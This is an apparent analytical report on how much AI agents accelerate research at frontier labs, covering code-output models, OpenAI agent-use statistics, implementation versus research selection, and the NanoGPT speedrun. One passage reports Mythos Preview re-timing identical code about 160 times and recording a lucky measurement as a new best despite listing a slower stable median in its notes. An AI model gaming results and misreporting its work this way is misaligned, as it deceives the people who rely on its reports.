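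Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." It also says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. Since the amount of code merged per engineer has grown eightfold, the remaining fifth would be 1.6 times everything an engineer used to merge. Anthropic explains that this remainder includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's code that its tracking misses, so it does not show that engineers are writing code faster themselves. A count of merged lines therefore includes some that no person or AI model wrote.

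Code volume has also grown rapidly outside the frontier labs. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. At that rate, the yearly total would rise about fourteenfold. Some of the growth may come from new users or smaller commits, and programmers everywhere are unlikely to have become several times as productive within a year.

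### From code to researcher uplift

In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working to explain the eightfold increase. He divided their work into coding and everything else, such as planning, writing and talking to colleagues, and combined the two in a Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

The exponent *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it to one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. If code output grows eightfold and AI doesn't help with other work, research output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. This figure is a serial researcher uplift, not a progress multiplier.

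The estimate depends heavily on the time share. The same formula gives an uplift of 2x if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4x if they spent two thirds. Kwa acknowledges that a more thorough analysis would vary the time share.

#### Why substitutability hardly matters

Kwa repeated the calculation with CES functions, varying the elasticity of substitution *σ* between code and other work. The table applies his results to a 40-hour week in which a researcher used to spend 20 hours coding.

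| *σ* | Speedup per hour of coding | Hours of coding now | Hours of other work now | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 1.4 | 38.6 | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 7 | 33 | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 20 | 20 | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 33 | 7 | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 38 | 2 | 3.07x |

In every row, the researcher now produces about as much code in a week as she could once have written in 160 hours. When *σ* is low, she soon has all the code she can use and spends the time saved on other work, so she would merge eight times as much code only if agents had made coding extraordinarily fast. When *σ* is high, she codes almost all week, so a modest speedup is enough to explain the extra code. The uplift is near 2.8x in both cases.

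The agreement is partly luck. If *U* is the uplift and *M* is the growth in code output, a small move of *σ* away from 1 changes ln *U* by about

*β*(1 − *β*) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (*σ* − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when *M* is e², about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8. The estimate will become less stable if code output keeps growing. At 20 times the old output, the uplift would be 3.4x with an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0x with an elasticity of 2.

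Kwa nevertheless considers code output more informative than coding speed, because it also reflects how researchers rearranged their time. If someone knew only that an hour of coding had become eight times as productive, the same two elasticities would give uplifts of 2.2x and 4.5x.

If code and other work are perfect complements, where *σ* is zero, research needs them in fixed proportions. Even if agents wrote code instantly, the researcher could at most double her other work by spending her whole week on it, so she would need only twice as much code as before. Kwa rules this case out because Anthropic's code output rose eightfold.

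His conclusion assumes that researchers write code only when it helps their research. Someone confident that code and other work are strong complements could instead infer from the eightfold increase that researchers are producing far more code than they can use in their research.

#### When some code matters more

Agents probably speed up throwaway scripts more than code in which a mistake would have serious consequences. Kwa therefore made a second version of the model that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code. He assumed that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so a 27x speedup on low-stakes code would mean a 3x speedup on high-stakes code. He also assumed that the two kinds of code are poor substitutes for each other.

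| Share of old coding time spent on low-stakes code | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4x | 2.1x | 2.33x |
| 70% | 13.8x | 2.4x | 2.39x |
| 50% | 22.6x | 2.8x | 2.49x |
| 30% | 44.9x | 3.6x | 2.66x |

The uplift is lower than before because most of the extra lines are the less valuable kind, so in this version eight times as many lines are worth only 5.4 to 7.1 times as much. Kwa considers shares outside the table implausible, since a smaller share would require speedups above 45x and a larger one would leave researchers almost no high-stakes coding. The true range is somewhat wider than 2.33x to 2.66x, because changing how well one kind of code can replace the other moves the results at either end by 11% to 17%.

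### Why the estimate could be too high

AI models may write more lines of code than people do to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it (95% confidence interval). Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of only 1.84x to 2.08x.

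Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. Anthropic's output per person was already 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was writing most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, and Kwa says the newer models were not much wordier than the older ones. The argument is reasonable but, as Kwa recognizes, incomplete, because researchers who produce more code than they can read may stop noticing how bloated it has become.

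The extra code may also do little for research. At METR, people have used AI to build a diagram of every dependency in a project, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Suppose that half of Anthropic's new code is like this and worth a tenth as much as ordinary code. The eightfold increase would then be equivalent to a 4.4-fold increase in ordinary code, about the same reduction as for wordiness, and the simple formula would give 2.1x.

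Work that nobody would do by hand can still be valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But such fixes may help users of Anthropic's products more than they help its research. Kwa points out that if the gains were concentrated in jobs outside research, research would have sped up less than he estimates.

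His model also requires people to divide their time in whatever way is best for research. They may instead write code because agents have made it fun, or because their managers encourage them to use AI. He expects this error to grow as agents improve, whereas wordiness should inflate the count by a fairly constant factor.

Using an average may also introduce error. The eightfold figure is total output divided by the number of contributors, so a few people with large teams of agents can raise it a lot. If one contributor in ten merged 62 times as much code as before and the rest merged twice as much, the average increase would still be eightfold. Applying Kwa's formula to each person separately would then give an average uplift of about 2.1x instead of 2.83x. Kwa notes that the eightfold figure does not describe the median contributor but makes no adjustment for this. How unevenly Anthropic's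 staff use agents is unknown, but usage at OpenAI is very uneven.

#### Disagreement within METR

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably given Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2x, and his best guess is about 2.5x. He presents this as a personal view that some colleagues at METR dispute. One of them, Nate Rush, agreed that an individual researcher could plausibly be twice as productive, but thought Kwa had inferred too much from a single number. Rush argued that if AI makes code 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase in code output is closer to 2.5-fold. The simple formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6x.

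The estimate could also be higher, because Kwa deliberately excludes any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made people 1.3 times as fast at that work too, his first estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. With Greenblatt's labor exponent, 1.6x and 3.22x correspond to algorithmic progress multipliers of about 1.3 and 1.9, and reasonable people could reach either figure from the same code.

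Kwa's estimate can be compared with the poll of 130 research staff, in which the typical answer was about 4x. According to Anthropic, the poll took place in March 2026 and asked about output on the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. Code output that quarter was 5.8 times its old level, which implies an uplift of 2.4x under the simple formula. For 4x to be right, AI would also have had to make other work about 2.75 times as fast. Correcting the poll for the overstatement in METR's trial lowers its figure to 2.7x, which is closer to the estimate from code. This modest agreement supports an uplift of between 2x and 3x that spring, although both corrections are rough.

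### Agent use at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use AI agents. On November 18, it published a second report with the same title, subtitled "The jagged frontier" because agents do well at some research tasks and badly at others. The November report divides its measurements into inputs (such as agent use and its cost relative to labor), the research process, and outputs. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describe many of the results.

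Agent use grew quickly between the two reports:

| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median agent use per researcher per day, at list prices | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Heavy users, per day | Over $7,000 (90th percentile) | Up to $23,000 |
| Workdays of agent time per researcher workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |

Until June, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at the busiest point of an average day. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

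METR's speedrun study valued human labor at $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. The median researcher's agents cost twice that at list price, but OpenAI presumably spends less to run its own models, and frontier researchers may well earn more than METR's rate. High spending shows that managers expect agents to be useful, but it does not measure how much they contribute.

A workday of agent time is just eight hours of an agent running. If agents contributed as much per hour as people do, each researcher would have the equivalent of nearly six extra colleagues, but OpenAI's staff value them less than that. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

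This answer implies a rough parallel labor acceleration of about 1.7. If six people with agents are as useful as ten without them, agents multiply the effective workforce by 10/6. Each researcher's 5.7 workdays of agent time would then add about as much as two thirds of a colleague, so a workday of agent time would be worth around an hour of a researcher's time. The true value may be higher, because losing four colleagues also means losing what they know, and because respondents who imagined keeping older agents would have valued only the improvement over those agents.

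#### What agents do all day

In September, OpenAI sorted its agents' text by research activity, using Epoch AI's categories. In January, most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring running experiments. High-level planning remained a tiny share, which fits reports that agents help less with research judgment than with carrying out a plan. But the share of text is a poor measure of importance, since a decision about what to try next may take one sentence and the code to test it thousands of lines.

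OpenAI also found signs that researchers were asking each other for help less often. Attendance at several teams' office hours, where colleagues could get help with broken experiments, fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, apparently without moving to another channel run by people. This saves time for both the person who would have waited for an answer and the person who would have given it, and most of that benefit would not show up in a count of merged code.

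### Where agents succeed and fail

The share of delegated tasks that agents finish is a closer measure of research output than the hours they run. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI estimated how often agents succeeded without intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed, so part of the increase may have come from researchers learning what to delegate.

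Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task to an agent, spends half an hour writing instructions and checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. With a 23% success rate, she needs 2.8 hours on average, only slightly less than three. With a 46% success rate, she needs 2.1 hours, which makes her about 1.4 times as fast. Doubling the success rate therefore turns a negligible gain into a useful one, though still one far smaller than the growth in agent use.

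In practice, she may get more from a failed attempt, because she can correct the agent instead of starting again. OpenAI said in September that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. Agents still save time on such tasks, but only while someone is available to watch them.

Agents' performance also varies between kinds of work. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. If a project needs both, the inference work will determine how long it takes. Researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgment.

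*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from these success rates that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. An extrapolation from benchmarks suggests that the best models in September could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a human 26.7 hours. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's internal data is 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. The gap is still 33-fold when he compares the same models.

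Some of that gap comes from the tasks rather than the agents. Naam discusses the objection that researchers may ask for something vague or impossible. They may also give agents hard tasks because they lose little if an attempt fails. But researchers' speed depends on how agents handle their actual work, so OpenAI's numbers are a better guide to uplift than benchmark results.

Anthropic's published success rates look much higher than OpenAI's. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A separate copy of Claude judged whether each session had clearly succeeded without corrections. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by how long a person would need, so the figures do not show that Anthropic's agents are twice as reliable.

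Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share, weighted by working time, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Like other measures of how much work AI does, it also doesn't show how much faster research gets done, since Claude could lead a quarter of the work without shortening the parts that delay a project.

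### Code, experiments and capabilities

OpenAI's November report measures output by lines of code changed, research experiments and a capabilities index called the OpenAI ECI. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) reads the report's charts as showing roughly eight times as many lines of code per contributor. But the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off, even though agent use had risen about tenfold since July.

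Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against a large acceleration from AI, reasoning that OpenAI's agents are not far behind Anthropic's and should produce similar effects. The contrast between code and experiments suggests that much of the new code is not leading to new experiments. It may go into analysis, tools or more complicated versions of experiments that researchers would have run anyway.

But the number of experiments depends on computing power as well as labor. OpenAI reported in September that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, and noted that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025. An incident that month suggests that its researchers wanted to run more experiments than its compute allowed. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the compute used for reinforcement-learning work on them fell by 59%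 in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute.

If chips are scarce, faster researchers may improve their experiments instead of running more of them. The number of experiments would then stay level while researchers learned more from each one. The number could also rise without any benefit if agents launched many near-duplicates. A count of the experiments that changed a later training run would be more useful, but OpenAI considers such direct measures complex to develop and validate.

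A capabilities index avoids this problem by scoring the models that the research produces. But it measures overall progress, including gains from more training compute, so it can't by itself show how much of the improvement came from AI assistance.

### What activity can establish

Activity records are good evidence of heavy agent use among researchers and of when it began. A large coding speedup should increase the amount of code at least somewhat, so flat code output at Anthropic would have been a strong reason to doubt its staff's estimates. The eightfold rise is weaker evidence for those estimates, because code that is easy to produce can accumulate whether or not research speeds up. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its activity measures, because the hardest work to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

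Anthropic's code output per person more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. If that code sped up research, Anthropic's models should have begun to improve faster in the following months. Outsiders can check this against benchmark scores.

The companies could narrow the range of estimates with information they already have. Anthropic could publish how much time its researchers spend coding now and how much they spent before, which would replace Kwa's assumption of one half and give an estimate of *σ*. It could also separate research code from product code. To measure wordiness, it could have an AI model remove every unnecessary line from samples of old human code and new AI code, then check that both still work. If the AI code shrank by half and the human code by a tenth, AI would be using 1.8 times as many lines for the same work. That is almost exactly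 the value Kwa had to take from ten developers using much older models.

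## Speeding up engineering and choosing research directions

Agents have increased labs' code output far more than the number of experiments labs run. How much this speeds up research depends on whether progress is limited mainly by carrying out experiments or by choosing the right ones.

### Implementation and selection

Kokotajlo and Lifland call engineering "implementation" and choosing research directions "selection". Selection also includes interpreting results, and it takes research taste. Two researchers who write equally good code at the same speed can still make very different progress if one keeps testing ideas that stop working in larger models.

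Some forecasters expect AI to automate implementation first, because there is plenty of code to learn from and a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. It is much harder to check whether a research idea was worth pursuing, since the answer may take months to emerge and experts may disagree about it.

The boundary between engineering and choosing research directions is blurred in practice. An agent investigating why a network slows down makes dozens of small decisions about what to look at next. Anthropic says its own staff progress from fixing faults that someone else has described, to finding methods for reaching a goal, to deciding which problems a team should work on. By mid-2026, it considered Claude able to find its own method for a vaguely described engineering problem, and at least as good as skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Claude was still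 much worse than people at choosing goals.

Ordinary users divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of those about how to do it to Claude.

### The bottleneck argument

If AI mainly helps with implementation, there is a simple argument that it can't speed up research very much:

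1. AI speeds up coding far more than it speeds up the rest of research.
2. The other steps, such as waiting for experiments and discussing results, take as long as before.
3. Every research project still needs all of these steps, one after another, and achieves as much as before.
4. The other steps therefore limit the speed of research, however fast coding becomes.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the size of the limit. If coding takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

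overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A ten-day project might consist of five days of coding, three days of waiting for experiments, and two days of planning and analysis. If coding becomes 100 times as fast, it takes 0.05 days, but the project still takes 5.05 days. The overall speedup is 1.98, just below the limit of 2 if coding took no time.

| Share of time spent coding | Coding 5x as fast | Coding 10x as fast | Coding 100x as fast | Limit |
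|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25x | 1.29x | 1.33x | 1.33x |
| 50% | 1.67x | 1.82x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 75% | 2.5x | 3.1x | 3.9x | 4x |

If coding takes half of a project's time without AI, raising the coding speedup from 5x to 100x makes the whole project only 19% faster. Further improvements in coding agents would soon make little difference, unless they also changed something besides coding speed.

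Anthropic has already run into such limits. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck. Staff also came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue, so choosing well among them matters more.

The arithmetic is sound, but Kokotajlo and Lifland don't accept the premise that the rest of research would stay the same if coding sped up 100-fold. They do agree that experiments and analysis would become bottlenecks.

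### Using cheap engineering to improve experiments

A lab with almost unlimited coding labor could have agents look for bugs before each experiment, watch it overnight, and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. The agents could also rewrite the code to use the chips more fully. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that reducing this kind of waste would make research 1.2 to 2 times as fast. They give the same range for switching to smaller experiments where possible, and 1.1 to 1.5 times for more elaborate experiments that test several things at once.

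The lab could also concentrate its chips on one project at a time. At present, a team that got all of the lab's compute instead of a fifth might work only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the same team might work five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this flexibility would speed up the lab's research by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

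Such changes can raise the speedup above the twofold limit. Suppose that bugs ruin one in four runs of the ten-day project, so a usable result takes 13.3 days on average. With coding 100 times as fast, and with checks that reduce failures to one in twenty, a result takes 5.3 days, which is 2.5 times as fast as the original 13.3. If smaller experiments and early stopping also halve the waiting time, it takes 3.7 days, or 3.6 times as fast. The speedup still has a limit, but a higher one, and planning and analysis now take more than half of the time.

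The size of these gains at a real lab is uncertain, because the ranges are guesses and multiplying them can count the same benefit twice. For example, if an agent has already made a run much shorter, stopping it early saves less time. When Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same method to estimate the effect of an AI that could also do selection, they got a multiplier of 417, which they thought was too high, and settled on 25, relying mostly on surveys. That is a reason to be cautious about the smaller factors too.

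Smaller experiments can also mislead. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 study by the AI company Prime Intellect, gives two examples involving the Chinese model Kimi K3. The model used a quick numerical simulation to tune part of an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a language model's weights during training. The new settings looked nearly perfect in the simulation but made the result of a real training run slightly worse. Kimi K3 also built a toy problem to find out why a different optimizer was failing, and repaired the optimizer, but in a real run the repaired version was still worse than the usual method. The small tests were useful for finding faults, but they couldn't show whether an idea was good.

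### Replacing good choices with more attempts

If testing an idea takes little work, a lab can try more ideas that fail. A researcher whose ideas work one time in ten will find as many improvements as a colleague whose ideas work one time in five, if she tests twice as many ideas.

Anthropic similarly argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It therefore expects AI to keep accelerating research even if Claude never develops good research taste.

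But the researcher with worse ideas also needs twice as much experiment compute. The extra compute matters a great deal for ideas that a lab can judge only by training a large model, though it hardly matters for a test that takes two minutes on a few chips. Anthropic has pointed out that promising ideas need testing at scale.

Agents can also run out of ideas. METR (2026) compares research to picking apples, where an agent quickly collects the fruit within its reach but can't reach any higher when it is run a second time. This would explain why an agent that achieves more than a person for the first $1,000 can't achieve twice as much for $2,000.

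An earlier test by Prime Intellect, in May 2026, is consistent with this. Over about 10,000 runs, agents beat the human record in a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. They were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. One agent could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

### Faster progress through better selection

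Better selection of experiments avoids Amdahl's limit because it makes each experiment more valuable instead of shortening a step. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. With such an AI, progress could more than double even if implementation still took half of researchers' time. The gains from better selection and faster coding also multiply. If the experiments in the ten-day project became three times as valuable and coding became 100 times as fast, progress would be 5.9 times as fast, compared with 1.98 times for faster coding alone.

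Researchers seem to have plenty of room to choose better ideas. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. If 12 of the roughly 16 hours of work behind each 1% improvement went into failed ideas, someone who avoided half of the failures would need only 10 hours and progress 1.6 times as fast. Nobody could avoid all of them, because running the experiment is often the only way to learn that an idea is bad.

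#### A survey of eight researchers

To find out how much selection matters at frontier labs, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends between November 2024 and March 2025, all current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. They had expected an answer of about 4x. The median answer was 6.25x overall, and 3.25x from research taste alone.

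If the two medians are comparable, all other skills combined account for a factor of only about 1.9. Taste would then matter more than engineering, even among people the labs hired for both.

This is very weak evidence. The sample was tiny, and friends of the forecasters may share their views about AI. Nobody has worked at a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best researcher, so the respondents had nothing to check their answers against. They may also have credited their most successful colleagues with results that came partly from luck, extra compute or other people's work. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite the very high pay of top researchers as further support, but companies may also pay researchers well to keep them from joining competitors, so pay is an imprecise guide to how much they speed up research.

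Kokotajlo and Lifland use the 3.25 ratio to forecast what AI could do beyond the human range. They define a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one that exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. They measure these gaps as ratios, so they square 3.25 and conclude that such an AI would make progress about ten times as fast as one that only matched the best human. But the answers of eight people can't rule out a true ratio of 1.5, which would give 2.25x, or 5, which would give 25x.

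Kokotajlo and Lifland also believe perfect selection could be at least 1,000 times as good as that of the best humans. They argue that differences between researchers show no sign of shrinking near the top, so human ability is probably not close to a ceiling. They acknowledge this is speculative. A wide spread among people suggests that some improvement on the best of them is possible, but it is weak evidence of how much.

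### Who had the ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun offers better data on where progress comes from, though on a much smaller scale than frontier research. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026) used Claude Code to help classify every record by how deep its idea was and where the idea came from.

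Ideas that contributors imported directly from existing papers or software made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas they adapted with significant changes contributed another factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented contributed a factor of 1.6, or about a seventh of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Ideas that METR rated as shallow or moderate together produced a 21-fold speedup, while those it rated as deep or a breakthrough contributed a factor of about 1.5. One record came from switching to a newly released software library, which made training 30% faster.

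This supports Anthropic's view that most progress is incremental, but it may understate the value of deep ideas. The one breakthrough METR identified was Muon, an optimizer that developers later used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, and the time saved in the speedrun doesn't reflect that benefit. Inventions also became more common as contributors ran out of existing methods to borrow. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. A frontier lab that has already adopted most published methods may also have to rely more on inventions.

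Four of the records, all from late 2025 or early 2026, officially credit an AI agent alongside a person. The agents were specialised research systems rather than general coding assistants. They improved how the program divided work between chips, used memory, and scheduled training. One agent, Station, also found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

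METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, and none was a new invention. Four contributions are too few to show that the agents were less inventive than people. If a third of the agents' ideas had been inventions, as in the later records generally, there would still be about a one in five chance of seeing none in four. METR also doesn't know how much direction the agents received from their human partners, how much compute they used, or how many of their attempts failed.

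### Testing research judgment at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic attributed some of Mythos Preview's apparent discoveries to "reliable execution of a human-specified approach," and its staff listed research taste among the model's weaknesses. The model did better in a test by outside researchers, who gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem. It found four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement these four insights. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it ran short of time. It also judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The problem had a clear measure of success and gave quick feedback, so it was probably easier for an AI than most research.

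An example from Anthropic shows how AI can run more experiments without producing more knowledge. After Mythos Preview had finished optimizing a piece of code, it ran about 160 further experiments, mostly re-timing identical code to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded one such measurement as a new best result, although it had listed a slower time in its notes as the stable median. Several Anthropic employees had been working full-time for months on recurring problems like this, and the company did not think better instructions would solve them.

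Anthropic did not reverse its overall judgment with the next Mythos model, Mythos 5. Its system card rated the model's ability to automate AI research as "well below the capability level of our human engineers."

#### Predicting the next step

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports a more direct test of selection. It reviewed real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It then showed different Claude models the work up to each of these points and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher made the better choice.

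Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these results don't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgment than they did. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

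The model's overall success rate depends on how often researchers go wrong. If one decision in five is a detour, a model that succeeds on 64% of detours and 20% of other decisions would make the better choice about 29% of the time. It could still help by suggesting alternatives if someone could tell which ones to follow, but a researcher who reliably knew when she was about to take a detour would not need the model's advice.

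The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone, because both models were tested on the same situations. It suggests that judgment about small next steps was improving quickly. The test did not cover whether judgment about which problems to work on was also improving.

### Projects led by AI

Anthropic also let agents run an entire safety research project. The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. Researchers compare the weaker model's performance with the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, and measure how much of that gap a method closes. If the weaker model scored 60% and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80%, a method that scored 70% would close half of the gap.

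Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97% using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. This is the strongest evidence from Anthropic that AI can both choose research directions and carry them out.

However, people had already chosen the problem and decided how to score the results. The agents' total working time was also about ten times that of two people in an ordinary week, so the result doesn't show that the agents made better choices. Their method also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which can determine whether an idea has any value to a lab trying to improve its products.

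Prime Intellect's August study tested how well agents could direct their own work over longer periods. It gave 18 models a tuned but outdated NanoGPT program that needed 3,290 training steps to reach a set level of performance, compared with the human record of 2,600. The models had no internet access, and in 153 runs, some lasting more than a week, they tried to reduce the number of steps. The best, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record.

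Most of the models found similar ideas, but the better ones ran experiments and interpreted the results more carefully. Weaker models often gave up on an idea after one bad result, even when a bug in their own code had caused it. Stronger models repeated experiments when the result was unclear and went back to failed ideas after other parts of the program had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. These skills are part of research taste, so the study is some evidence that the best models' taste was improving.

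Even so, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and all the successful ideas resembled published ones. The models also knew from the start that a better solution existed, something researchers at the frontier usually don't know.

Agents seem to be much better at rediscovering known improvements than at finding new ones. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap in Prime Intellect's study. When METR started the same model from a recent record in another version of the speedrun, the model reduced the training time by only about 1.5%. The contests had different rules and budgets, but the difference in results is large. A lab already uses the best methods it knows, so its progress depends more on finding new ones.

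Weak judgment about new directions would eventually limit how much AI can speed up research, but it may not be doing so yet. Lorica reports that METR assessed Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where choosing a direction matters less. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see whether it covered the choice of research directions.

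## Whether AI capabilities are improving faster, and why

If AI is speeding up research at frontier labs, the labs' models should be improving faster than they used to. To test this, researchers compare the current pace of improvement with an earlier trend, then estimate how much of the change came from AI assistance. Because this approach measures outcomes, it doesn't depend on what staff believe about their own productivity, and extra code that doesn't improve the models can't inflate the result.

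The last step is the hardest. Suppose that a lab's overall progress becomes twice as fast while its training compute keeps growing as before. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of progress, they must now be improving 2.5 times as fast. But 2.5 is the progress multiplier only if researchers without AI would have stayed at the old pace. If a new training method would have made overall progress 1.6 times as fast anyway, the multiplier is only about 1.3. (With the old overall pace set at 1, algorithms would have contributed 1.27 without AI and contribute 1.67 with it.)

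### How a capabilities index works

Because a capabilities index combines many benchmarks, it can outlast any one of them, and researchers can use it to compare models that never took the same tests. The usual method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how the group used it to build an index of mathematical ability. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

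probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* (theta) is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, a model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% at an ability of 1 and 88% at an ability of 2.

A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain which models answered which questions correctly. If an old model solved most of an easy benchmark and almost none of a hard one, and a new model solved half of the hard one, the method can place the new model well above the old one even if the new model was never tested on the easy benchmark. Epoch AI scaled the results so that Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, to match its general index, the ECI. One point on either index is therefore a twentieth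 of the distance between those two models.

### Why the trend depends on the analyst's choices

A nonlinear change of scale can make steady progress look like it is speeding up. Suppose that a lab's best model gains 10 points a year on a capability index, and that every 10 points quadruples its time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. If the horizon starts at 1 hour, it reaches 4 hours after one year and 16 after two. Progress is steady on the index but accelerates when measured in hours, with a gain of 3 hours in the first year and 12 in the second.

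*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units the way degrees Celsius do. Plotting time horizons on a logarithmic scale doesn't solve the problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving series of models would therefore appear to progress quickly from 3 to 30 minutes and then slow down between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

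The trend also depends on which models it includes. Successive industry-best scores may come from different companies. OpenAI and later Anthropic each took the lead after the separate speedups that nostalgebraist pointed out, but the frontier as a whole did not double its speed twice.

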